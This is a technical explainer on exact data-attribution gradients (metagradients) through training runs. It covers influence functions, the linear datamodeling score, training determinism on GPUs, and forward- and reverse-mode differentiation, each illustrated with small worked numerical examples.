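# Computing the exact gradient of a trained model's output with respect to training-example weights

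## The trained model's output as a function of example weights

The gradient of a trained model's output with respect to training-example weights is a list of numbers, one for each training example. Each number is the rate at which a chosen output of the model, such as its error on one test question, would change if that example had counted slightly more during training. Researchers compute the list to find the training examples behind a particular answer, or to predict how the model would have turned out without them.

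The most direct way to answer such questions is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing 50,000 images one at a time takes 50,000 extra training runs, and a pool of n examples has 2ⁿ possible subsets. Derivatives offer a shortcut because a function's slope at one point can be used to estimate its values nearby. Using them requires a function that takes the choice of training data as a numerical input and returns a single number.

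### How a model trains

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. The loss ℓᵢ(θ) is a number that grows with the model's error on training example i, and training lowers the total loss over all the examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

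θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Full-batch training computes gₜ from every example at every step. On a large dataset that costs too much, so most training runs use a minibatch Bₜ, a small group of examples that changes from step to step. Gradient descent on minibatches is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Adam, a common choice for language models, adds two running averages for each parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares:

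m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · gₜ

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²

The constants β₁ and β₂ lie a little below 1, so the influence of old gradients fades gradually. Adam moves each parameter by an amount proportional to m divided by the square root of v, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Because of this division, consistently large gradients do not produce outsized steps. The next step depends on m and v as well as on θ, so the parameters alone do not determine how training continues. The optimizer state sₜ is everything one step passes to the next, which is θₜ for plain SGD and (θₜ, mₜ, vₜ) for Adam.

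### From weights to a single number

Now give each training example a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss. The gradient at step t becomes

gₜ = Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summed over the examples i in the minibatch Bₜ.

An example with a weight of 1 is trained on as usual, a weight of 0 removes its loss, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. Including or excluding an example is a binary choice, so it has no derivative, but a weight can change by a small amount, such as from 1 to 0.999. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes such weights as a continuous relaxation of the discrete choice of data.

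The notation that has become usual in this field is the one in Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on computing this gradient for neural networks. The learning algorithm A takes the weight vector w and returns the trained model, A(w). Everything else about the training run belongs to A and stays fixed, including the architecture, the learning rate, the starting parameters and the order of the examples; otherwise the same weights could produce different models. The measurement φ is a single number read off the trained model. It can be the loss on one test image. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, used the negative log-probability that a small language model assigned to the one token (a word or piece of a word) following a held-out passage of 512 tokens. Chaining the two gives the function whose gradient is wanted:

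f(w) = φ(A(w))

In linear regression, A returns the line that minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, and φ might be the squared error at one test point. In this case f has a closed formula. For a neural network it doesn't, so evaluating f at a new w means training a new model.

Work on f constantly uses two tables of derivatives, the Jacobian and the Hessian. A Jacobian contains the first derivatives of a function with several inputs and several outputs. The Jacobian of the trained parameters with respect to the weights has one row per parameter and one column per training example. Column i is the direction in which the trained parameters shift when example i gains weight. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. It describes curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. For the image classifier that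 Chen and colleagues trained, with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the Jacobian would have 500 billion entries and the Hessian 100 trillion.

### A training run with one parameter

A single parameter and two training examples are enough to show all these parts at work. Let the losses be

ℓ₁(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² and ℓ₂(θ) = ½(θ − 3)²

so that the first example alone would draw θ to 1 and the second alone would draw it to 3. Their gradients are θ − 1 and θ − 3. Train with full-batch steps on the weighted sum of the losses, with a learning rate of 0.25, from the starting point θ₀ = 0. Let the measurement be the parameter itself, φ(θ) = θ. Each step is then

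θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 0.25 · [w₁(θₜ − 1) + w₂(θₜ − 3)]

With both weights at 1 the bracket equals 2θₜ − 4, and the run goes as follows.

| Step t | θₜ | Gradient, 2θₜ − 4 | θₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.75 |

Every step halves the remaining distance to 2, the point midway between 1 and 3 where the two gradients cancel. After three steps f(1, 1) = 1.75, and with further training it would approach 2 without reaching it. So f depends on the particular training run, including its length, and its value need not be the output at the minimum of the loss. The Hessian here is a single number, w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the Jacobian of θ with respect to the weights is one row of two entries.

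### What the gradient predicts

Write **1** for the vector of all ones, the weights of ordinary training. The gradient ∇f(**1**) has n entries, and entry i is ∂f/∂wᵢ, the response of the measurement to an infinitesimal change in the weight of example i. Engstrom and colleagues use the name metagradient for any gradient taken through a whole training run, whatever feature of the set-up varies; Ilyas and Engstrom call the version for example weights the exact influence function. It gives a straight-line forecast of f:

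f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + ∇f(**1**) · (w − **1**)

The dot means multiplying each weight change by the matching gradient entry and summing the products. The formula is the first-order prediction, which consists of the first two terms of a Taylor series. Removing a set S of examples changes their weights by −1 and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the predicted change in the measurement is minus the sum of the gradient entries for the examples in S.

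Suppose the measurement is a test loss of 0.80, and two training examples have gradient entries of +0.03 and −0.01. More weight on the first would raise the test loss, so that example is harmful, and the predicted loss after training without it is 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. The predicted loss without either example is 0.80 − (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.78. If the measurement were instead the score of the correct answer, a positive entry would mark a helpful example.

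One gradient therefore gives a forecast for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, as Chen and colleagues point out. However, the forecast for a group is always the sum of the forecasts for its members, which can be wrong. For example, removing one of two nearly identical photographs may change the output little because the other remains, while removing both may change it a good deal.

### A slight reduction and a full deletion

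A derivative with respect to an example's weight describes an infinitesimal change, while deleting the example changes its weight from 1 to 0. The jackknife, a statistical method, uses deletion to estimate how uncertain an estimate is. It leaves out each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and measures the spread of the results. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) observed that leaving out an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and letting the reduction shrink towards zero.

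The memorandum places both operations on one scale. Reduce the weight of observation i by ε, and the estimate changes by

−ε · Dᵢ + (ε²/2) · Dᵢᵢ − …

where Dᵢ and Dᵢᵢ are the first and second derivatives with respect to that weight. For a tiny ε the first term is all that matters. In a full deletion ε is as large as it can be, and the later terms, which the first-order prediction drops, may count. Jaeckel's weights start at 1/n, so deletion there means ε = 1/n; with weights that start at 1, deletion means ε = 1. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, add ε times an example's loss to the average loss, which makes deletion ε = −1/n and their derivative n times larger than ∂f/∂wᵢ. The predicted effect of a deletion comes out the same on all three scales.

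An ordinary average shows how much a forecast based on the derivative can differ from the true change. The derivative of the weighted mean M = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ with respect to wᵢ is (xᵢ − M) / Σwᵢ, a formula given in Jaeckel. With all weights equal to 1, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 have a mean of 6, so the derivative for 12 is (12 − 6)/4 = 1.5. If its weight falls to 0.9, the forecast drop in the mean is 0.15 and the true drop is about 0.154. If 12 is deleted, the forecast drop is 1.5, but the mean falls to 4, a drop of 2. When one of n equally weighted numbers is deleted, the forecast change is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is three quarters for four numbers and 99.9% for a thousand.

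*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for a class of estimates much broader than averages. The class consists of estimates that solve a weighted equation, including models that minimize a weighted loss. When a fixed number of examples is removed from a dataset of size N, the error of the straight-line forecast for the refitted parameters shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The proof requires smooth gradients with bounded averages and a Hessian that stays invertible over the whole range of allowed parameters. Neural networks do not generally satisfy the last condition. The result also doesn't cover removing a fixed fraction of the dataset, such as 5%, because the number of removed examples then grows with N. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how accurate the straight-line forecast is for a neural network.

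Jaeckel's derivative also has roots in the study of robust estimates, which a few extreme observations cannot ruin. Frank Hampel had defined an "influence curve" in 1968 as the effect on an estimate of adding a very small amount of data at a point x. Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021), in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, trace both lines to work by Richard von Mises in 1947 and describe them as differently motivated routes to the same formula for the variance of an estimate, the sum of the squared Dᵢ divided by n². The statisticians wanted that variance, but Koh and Liang brought the derivative into modern machine learning to find which training examples lay behind a given prediction. They worked it out for a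 model at the minimum of its loss. Replacing that minimum with the result of an actual training run leads to the f(w) defined above.

### Scoring predictions against retrained models

The usual test of predictions about removed data is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares predicted with actual measurements on models trained without random parts of the data. It comes from *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced a fast approximate attribution method. Park and colleagues proposed the LDS as an alternative to existing checks. They argued that inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, that comparing scores with the true effect of leaving out each example takes too much computation for large models, and that success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, may depend on the details of that task.

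The comparison uses Spearman correlation, which looks only at order. Rank the predictions from lowest to highest, rank the actual values in the same way, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties this equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference in rank within a pair. If four retrained models have actual losses of 0.82, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.97, and the predictions were 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90, then only the middle two are out of order. Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0.

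For one measurement, the LDS takes five steps:

1. Choose a fraction of the training data to remove, for example 1%, and draw m random sets of that size.
2. For each set, train a new model with the weights of the removed examples at zero and everything else as in the original run.
3. Record the measurement on each new model. These are the actual values.
4. For the same sets, compute the predicted values from the first-order formula, which takes no training.
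5. Calculate the Spearman correlation over the m pairs.

Researchers then average the score over many measurements, usually the losses on many test examples. Retraining, the second step, takes nearly all the computation. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models at removal fractions of 1% and 5%. The same models work for every test example, since only the measurement changes, but hundreds of repeat runs are infeasible for a large language model trained from scratch. In their language-model experiment, they repeated only the fine-tuning, a short further training of an existing model, on 2,048 examples.

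LDS also ignores the scale of a method's predictions. Because it uses only ranks, a method whose predictions were all a hundred times too large could still score a perfect 1. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two rival methods before plotting them beside the true losses, because the raw values were off by orders of magnitude. The removed sets are also random, so LDS does not directly test the removal of examples chosen for their large gradient entries.

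Published LDS figures also need checking before they are compared, because papers report the data fraction differently. Park and colleagues define the LDS by the fraction of data each new model keeps, while Ilyas and Engstrom, and Chen and colleagues, give the fraction removed, so "5%" in one convention is "95%" in the other. Park and colleagues also predict with the sum of the kept examples' scores, while the others use minus the sum of the removed examples' scores. These predictions differ only by a constant, the total over all examples, so their ranks are the same.

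## What a deterministic run fixes, and whose behaviour the gradient describes

For f(w) to depend only on the example weights, the rest of the training run must stay fixed. Ordinary training doesn't keep it fixed, because it uses random numbers in several places and the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

### Where randomness enters

A network trained from scratch starts from random parameters. The training code then shuffles the examples before splitting them into minibatches. Image training often adds augmentation, which randomly crops or flips each picture, and some networks use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step.

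A generator computes these random numbers as a long sequence from one starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence only if the software and hardware also match. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model trained so that outsiders can repeat and check any step. They found that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU (the kind of parallel chip used for most training) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. They therefore compute the i-th random value directly from the seed and i, which gives the same result everywhere. The order of the data must also be fixed, because standard data-loading code forms different batches when the number of GPUs changes.

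Continuing an interrupted training run exactly requires more than its parameters. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. A time limit stopped their main run at step 88,788 of 91,553, and they resumed it from the saved parameters, optimizer state, position in the data and state of the random-number generator.

### Why identical runs can differ on a GPU

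Setting the seeds does not control the order of additions. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *DASH* (Qiang, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example in single precision, which keeps about seven digits: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶. Most rounding differences in training are far smaller relative to the result, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

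A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. In the fastest method, atomic addition, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. This method is common in the backward pass (the calculation of gradients) of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens in a language model. Software libraries also choose among several programs for the same operation, and these programs may add in different orders. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one device typically repeats its results, but two GPU designs are not guaranteed to use the same program.

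Spreading the work over more GPUs changes the order again. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and then on four, with everything else the same. Repeating the two-GPU run reproduced it bit for bit, but moving to four GPUs changed the training loss. Even before training, the move changed some of the model's predicted tokens, 18 times as many with 4-bit numbers as with the usual 16-bit ones.

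### What reproducible arithmetic costs

Software can remove these differences by imposing one order of addition, which makes some processors wait for others, or by making the order irrelevant. *FoldAttention* (2026) takes the second approach. It rounds the partial sums onto a common grid and adds them as integers, which give the same total in any order.

The overhead depends mostly on how widely results must match. Donaghy and colleagues use "determinism" for identical results on the same machine and "reproducibility" for identical results across different hardware, which is much harder. PyTorch's deterministic mode provides only the first. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers one release on one platform. The overhead figures below come from 2026 papers with different baselines, so they show the rough scale but can't be used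 to rank the systems.

| System | What stays identical | Reported cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated runs with the same set-up | 2% more time | Rhyner and colleagues, from earlier work |
| FlashAttention-3, deterministic mode | Repeated backward passes of attention | Up to 37.9% lower speed in that pass | Qiang and colleagues |
| CertiSum | Runs on different numbers and makes of GPU | 11.8–60.5% more time per step on larger inputs | Rhyner and colleagues |
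| OPEN-1B | Runs on GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times slower | Donaghy and colleagues |

Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic attention pass up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the work so that processors wait less. They also report that making the other main operations in a language model deterministic usually adds little overhead. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end, so determinism is also practical at the largest scale.

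If every run uses the same hardware and the same division of work, computing an exact gradient requires only that training be reproducible on that setup. A researcher who spreads hundreds of retraining runs over several types of GPU would also need the results to match across GPU types, which is harder to guarantee.

### Two separate reasons for determinism

The first reason to fix the training run is that f must be a function, so the same training-example weights must always give the same output. Otherwise, comparing the original model with one retrained without some examples would mix the effect of removing those examples with random variation.

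The second reason is that computing the gradient usually requires replaying parts of training. Unrolled differentiation goes back through the training run from the last step to the first and needs the optimizer state at each step. Memory rarely holds all of these states, so the program recomputes many of them from checkpoints. If the replay reaches a slightly different θₜ, the program differentiates a step that the original run never took.

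If every optimizer state could be stored, replay would be unnecessary and only the first reason for determinism would remain. Replay has to reproduce only the original run, in which every weight is 1, but f must also be well defined at the weights used to test its predictions. Lee and colleagues therefore start their retraining checks from a stored optimizer state and keep the original data order.

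### Splitting the prediction error

Suppose that the run is not fixed, so f(w) varies with the seed, and that a method predicts f̂(w) for a given choice of training data. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of the prediction, averaged over seeds, into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

This follows from adding and subtracting E[f(w)] inside the square on the left and expanding. The cross term disappears because f(w) − E[f(w)] averages to zero. The first term on the right is the reducible error, which a better prediction can reduce to zero. The second is the irreducible error, the variance of the output over seeds, which doesn't depend on the prediction.

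For example, suppose training without a certain set of examples gives test losses of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on three equally likely seeds. A method that predicts 0.83 has a reducible error of 0.03² = 0.0009. The irreducible error is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067, so most of the error would remain even with the best single prediction, 0.80.

Fixing the seed and the arithmetic leaves one possible value of f(w) for each w, so the variance is zero and the second term vanishes. Ilyas and Engstrom call the resulting task single-model attribution. Perfect prediction is then possible in principle, although the first-order prediction can still be wrong. If the retrained models use new seeds, their outputs vary randomly, and even a perfect forecast of the average output will usually have an LDS below 1.

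### Three questions about the same data

Single-model attribution is about how one particular model would have differed if it had been trained on other data. Someone investigating a strange answer from a deployed model usually wants to know this. For someone choosing data for a future model, it is more useful to know how the training algorithm behaves on average, over many seeds, with and without the data.

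Both questions involve running training from the start. Often only the finished model is available, with no record of its starting parameters, data order or settings. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) instead ask how sensitive the finished model is to each example. In their reference procedure, they train one copy of the model further on the full dataset and another without example i, then compare the two outputs. Comparing the second copy with the original model would be misleading, because most models have not reached a minimum, so further training changes them even when the data stay the same. They average the results over random shuffles of the data.

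Wei and colleagues then tested how well methods that need less compute predict the result of this further training. Methods based on comparing gradients could be accurate at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence-function methods, which also use the curvature of the loss, stayed accurate for longer but never matched that early accuracy.

Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are accurate, because they may measure different effects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested this with a simple classifier of clothing images whose loss has a single minimum, so that they could calculate the effects accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of increasing their weights. The effect of one extra training step was nearly uncorrelated with the effect of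 changing the weights infinitesimally and retraining to the minimum.

### What it means to delete an example

Even with the run fixed, "the same training without example C" can mean several things. Suppose the shuffled data begin A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I and each batch holds four examples. Deleting C can leave a gap, so that the first batch is A, B, D and the second is still E, F, G, H. Or the later examples can move up, which makes the batches A, B, D, E and F, G, H, I. Every later full batch then loses one member and gains another.

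*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) raises this shift as a difficulty for any method that relies on a fixed seed. Language-model training can have a similar problem. Donaghy and colleagues join their documents into one stream and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens, so deleting a document would change where the later text is cut.

Setting an example's weight to 0 leaves a gap in its batch and keeps every other example in place, whereas deleting the example would ordinarily shift later examples into different batches. No choice of weights reproduces that shift, so the exact gradient does not predict its effect. The shift is also much like choosing a new seed, because it changes the order in which the model processes thousands of unrelated examples. Leaving a gap keeps this reordering out of the comparison, but the gradient then doesn't describe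 the run that ordinary training code would produce if someone deleted the example.

The next choice arises when the training code averages the losses in a batch, as it usually does. After a deletion, it can divide by the old number of examples or by the new one. Take a batch of four whose gradients for one parameter are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3. Deleting the example with gradient 3 gives 9/4 = 2.25 with the old count and 9/3 = 3 with the new one. The derivatives differ in the same way. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ and average ḡ, the derivative of the batch gradient with respect to wₖ, with all weights at 1, is

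gₖ / B with the old count, and (gₖ − ḡ) / B with the new count.

If the step divides by the number of examples left in the batch, deleting an example whose gradient equals the batch average has no direct effect on that step. If it still divides by the original batch size, the same deletion makes the step shorter, so removing a random 5% of the data shortens plain SGD's steps by about 5% on average. Ilyas and Engstrom use a weighted sum and don't rescale it after a deletion. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write an explicit average but keep dividing by the original count.

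Some cases are awkward under either convention. If every example in a batch has a weight of 0, dividing by the new count means dividing zero by zero. Dividing by the old count gives a gradient of zero, but Adam still moves the parameters because its running average includes earlier gradients. In networks with batch normalization, which rescales each example's internal values using averages over the batch, an example with a weight of 0 can still affect the others because the weight removes only its loss. If a model chooses or generates its own later training data, changing one example can change which data come next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate problem.

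None of these conventions is the only correct one, but a retraining test must use the same convention as the gradient it tests. Otherwise, a difference in definitions will appear as a prediction error.

### One seed or many

A natural objection to single-model attribution is that the seed is arbitrary. An example may look harmful only because of the batches that came just before it, and a new shuffle could make it helpful. Attributions that hold for only one seed are of little use to someone about to train with another.

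Lee and colleagues found strong evidence that rankings of individual examples depend on the run. They used exact gradients over short stretches of training to score 512-token blocks, and in most of their settings the scores predicted the results of retraining well within the same run. But correlations between rankings from different seeds were only 0.00 to 0.08. On identical blocks, changing the batch size, the optimizer or a numerical setting gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Broader patterns persisted across these changes, with blocks of worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Most settings used only one seed, and the models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

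Ilyas and Engstrom reply that a perfect method for predicting a single model's behaviour also gives the average behaviour of the training algorithm, since its predictions can be averaged over many seeds, but that an average can't be turned back into the outcome for one seed. The reply is right in principle. In practice, each seed needs its own training run and gradient, and averaging doesn't remove errors that first-order predictions make in the same direction on every seed.

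Averaging could also require many seeds. Suppose the scores from any two seeds have a Pearson correlation of 0.05. The averages of two separate groups of K seeds then have a correlation of 0.05K / (1 + 0.05(K − 1)), which reaches 0.8 only at K = 76. Scores averaged over whole categories of data should need fewer seeds, since they already combine many examples.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing data changes that distribution, including its average. This view helps to explain why attribution methods have often failed to predict the effect of removing a single example. In their experiment, predicted and actual outputs for individual seeds were almost uncorrelated, because the variation between seeds was much larger than the effect of one example, but the averages over seeds correlated clearly. They conclude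 that leave-one-out prediction works but is noisy.

They also compared how well the two approaches improved an image classifier's accuracy by removing 5,000 training images. Choosing the images by their average predicted effect over ten seeds improved accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each seed. This supports averaging for data selection, but the experiment used influence functions, which approximate the effect of a deletion, so it doesn't show how exact gradients for the individual seeds would have performed.

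The average can also miss a training point's effect on how much predictions vary from seed to seed. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more. The second point was more influential by a measure that compares whole distributions.

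## Differentiating through every training step

A fixed training run is one long calculation made of steps, each of which turns one optimizer state into the next. Software can differentiate any single step, and unrolled differentiation uses the chain rule to combine these derivatives into the derivative of the whole run.

The gradient has to include indirect effects. *Backpropagation Through Time* (Werbos, 1990) gives a small example with two equations, z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 raises z₃ by 3 directly. It also raises z₂ by 4, which adds another 20 to z₃, so the total effect is 23. Similarly, a training example's weight directly affects the steps whose minibatch contains the example, and it indirectly affects every later step, because those steps start from parameters that the example has already changed.

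### Forward mode

*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to organize the calculation. It focuses on hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate, but the same equations apply to example weights.

Write a training step as sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w), and let the run have T steps, from the starting state s₀ to the final state s_T. Two Jacobians describe what a small change does at step t:

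- Jₜ is the derivative of sₜ₊₁ with respect to sₜ. It gives the effect of a change in the state before the step.
- Cₜ is the derivative of sₜ₊₁ with respect to w when sₜ stays the same. It gives the direct effect of the weights, with one column per training example.

Let Zₜ be the total derivative of the state sₜ with respect to the weights, including all indirect effects. The starting state does not depend on the weights, so Z₀ = 0. The chain rule then gives

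Zₜ₊₁ = Jₜ Zₜ + Cₜ

The first term passes earlier effects through the current step, and the second adds the step's own direct effect. After the last step, multiplying Z_T by the gradient of the measurement gives ∇f = ∇φ(s_T) · Z_T. This method, called forward mode, can run alongside training and discard each state after use.

### Reverse mode

For a run of three steps, substituting the recursion into itself gives

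∇f = ∇φ(s₃) · (J₂J₁C₀ + J₂C₁ + C₂)

Each term carries the direct effect of one step through all the later steps and converts it into a change in the measurement. Forward mode computes these products from the right, starting with J₁C₀. Matrix products give the same result however they are grouped, so a program can also use reverse mode, which starts from the left with ∇φ(s₃) · J₂.

Let λₜ be the gradient of the final measurement with respect to the state sₜ. It is a row of numbers, one for each number in the state. Reverse mode starts at the end of the run and works back:

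λ_T = ∇φ(s_T)

λₜ = λₜ₊₁ Jₜ

∇f = Σ λₜ₊₁ Cₜ, summed over the steps t = 0 to T − 1

At each step, the program loads or recomputes the state sₜ, adds the contribution λₜ₊₁Cₜ to a running total, and then computes λₜ for the step before. Engstrom and colleagues get both quantities from the same automatic differentiation software that computes gradients during training. They multiply the step's output by λₜ₊₁, which they treat as a constant, to get a single number, λₜ₊₁ · hₜ(sₜ, w). The derivative of this number with respect to w is the contribution, and its derivative with respect to sₜ is λₜ.

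### The one-parameter run, worked both ways

In the earlier three-step example, two training examples pulled a single parameter towards 1 and 3 with a learning rate of 0.25, and the measurement was the parameter itself. With both weights at 1, Jₜ = 1 − 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, so each step halves a small change in θₜ. The direct effect of the first example's weight at step t is −0.25(θₜ − 1).

| Step t | θₜ | Direct effect of w₁ | Forward: sensitivity after the step | Reverse: λₜ₊₁ | Reverse: contribution |
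|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.125 | −0.0625 | 1 | −0.125 |

The forward column runs from top to bottom. Each entry is half the one above plus the direct effect in its own row. The reverse columns run from bottom to top. λ starts at 1 and halves at each earlier step, and each contribution is λ times the direct effect. The three contributions add up to −0.0625, which is also the last forward entry.

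At step 0 the parameter was below 1, so extra weight on the first example increased it. At step 1 the parameter was exactly 1, where that example's gradient is zero. At step 2 it was above 1, so the extra weight decreased it. The increase from step 0 was twice as large as the decrease from step 2, but steps 1 and 2 shrank it to a quarter of its original size, so the net effect on the parameter is negative.

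Each forward entry is the gradient for a run that stops at that step. More weight on the first example would raise the result of a one-step run by 0.25 per unit of weight, but would lower the result of the three-step run. The reverse contributions divide the gradient of the full run among its steps. The same backward pass also gives the derivative for the second example. That example's direct effects are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375, so its contributions are 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.375, which total 0.8125. Forward mode would need a second column of sensitivities for this derivative.

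Werbos advises testing gradient programs by changing an input slightly and running the calculation again. If w₁ falls to 0.999, the derivative predicts a rise of 0.0000625 in the final parameter, and repeating the three steps gives a rise of 0.0000624. Such a test would catch an easily overlooked mistake in the reverse-mode pseudocode of Franceschi and colleagues, which stops before adding the first step's contribution, although their equations include it. Following the pseudocode literally would give a derivative of −0.125 here instead of −0.0625.

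### How one example's effect travels through SGD

For plain SGD the state is just the parameter vector, and a step with weighted losses is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summed over the minibatch.

Its derivative with respect to θₜ is I − ηₜHₜ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Hₜ is the Hessian of the weighted minibatch loss. Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is −ηₜ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) if example i is in the minibatch and zero if it is not. Suppose the run uses example i once, at step t, and let k = T − 1 be the last step. Then

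∂f/∂wᵢ = −ηₜ · ∇φ(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηₖHₖ) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

The formula reads from right to left. The example's gradient, times −ηₜ, is the extra displacement of the parameters when the example gains weight. Each factor I − ηH then describes how one later training step changes that displacement. Finally, the gradient of the measurement converts the resulting displacement into a change in the output. If training uses the example in several epochs (passes through the data), the derivative is the sum of these products, one for each use.

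In a direction where the loss has curvature h, a factor multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. The table uses a learning rate of η = 0.1 and assumes that the curvature stays constant.

| Curvature h | Factor per step | Effect on the displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1% remains after 10 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 37% remains after 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 1 | No change |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps |
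| 25 | −1.5 | Changes sign at each step and is 58 times larger after 10 steps |

Training therefore erases an example's effect quickly in sharply curved directions, as long as the learning rate is small enough, and preserves it in nearly flat ones. Negative curvature, which can occur in neural networks, amplifies the effect. A larger learning rate increases the example's initial displacement and also changes how quickly later steps shrink or enlarge it.

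In a real network, the Hessian and its directions of high and low curvature change from step to step. The order of the factors therefore matters, because multiplying the same matrices in another order generally gives a different result. This is one way shuffling the data affects the gradient with respect to an example's weight. Two examples with identical loss gradients at their own steps can still have different effects if different minibatches follow them.

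### Second derivatives without a Hessian

Each training step uses first derivatives of the loss, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives. Both modes need only the Hessian's product with a vector, not the full Hessian, which would be far too large to build at every step. The vector is a column of Zₜ in forward mode and λₜ₊₁ in reverse mode.

Automatic differentiation can compute such a product directly. Let L be the minibatch loss and u the vector. Automatic differentiation first computes the gradient ∇L(θ), then its inner product with u, which is a single number that depends on θ. The gradient of that number with respect to θ, with u held constant, is Hu.

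For the loss L = x²y and the vector u = (1, 2), the gradient of L is (2xy, x²), and its inner product with u is 2xy + 2x². Differentiating that inner product gives (2y + 4x, 2x), which equals (10, 2) at x = 1 and y = 3. The full Hessian at that point has the rows (6, 2) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by u gives the same result. Differentiating the inner product avoids building the Hessian and produces only one number per parameter.

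Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, use this method in a backward pass through training and note that it takes only a few lines of code. Like training time, the time for their pass is proportional to the number of steps, the batch size and the time to compute one gradient, although each backward step takes more work than a training step.

### One pass per weight or one per measurement

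Forward mode carries one column for every training-example weight, and each column needs its own Hessian-vector product at every step. With 50,000 training images, that means 50,000 products per step. But a finished column gives the effect of one image on every parameter, so a researcher can use it for any number of measurements with almost no extra computation.

Reverse mode carries one row, λₜ, per measurement. At each step, it collects the contributions for every example in the minibatch, so a single pass covers all 50,000 images. A second measurement starts from a different ∇φ(s_T), so it needs a new row at every step. Both modes take a lot of computation when there are many examples and many measurements.

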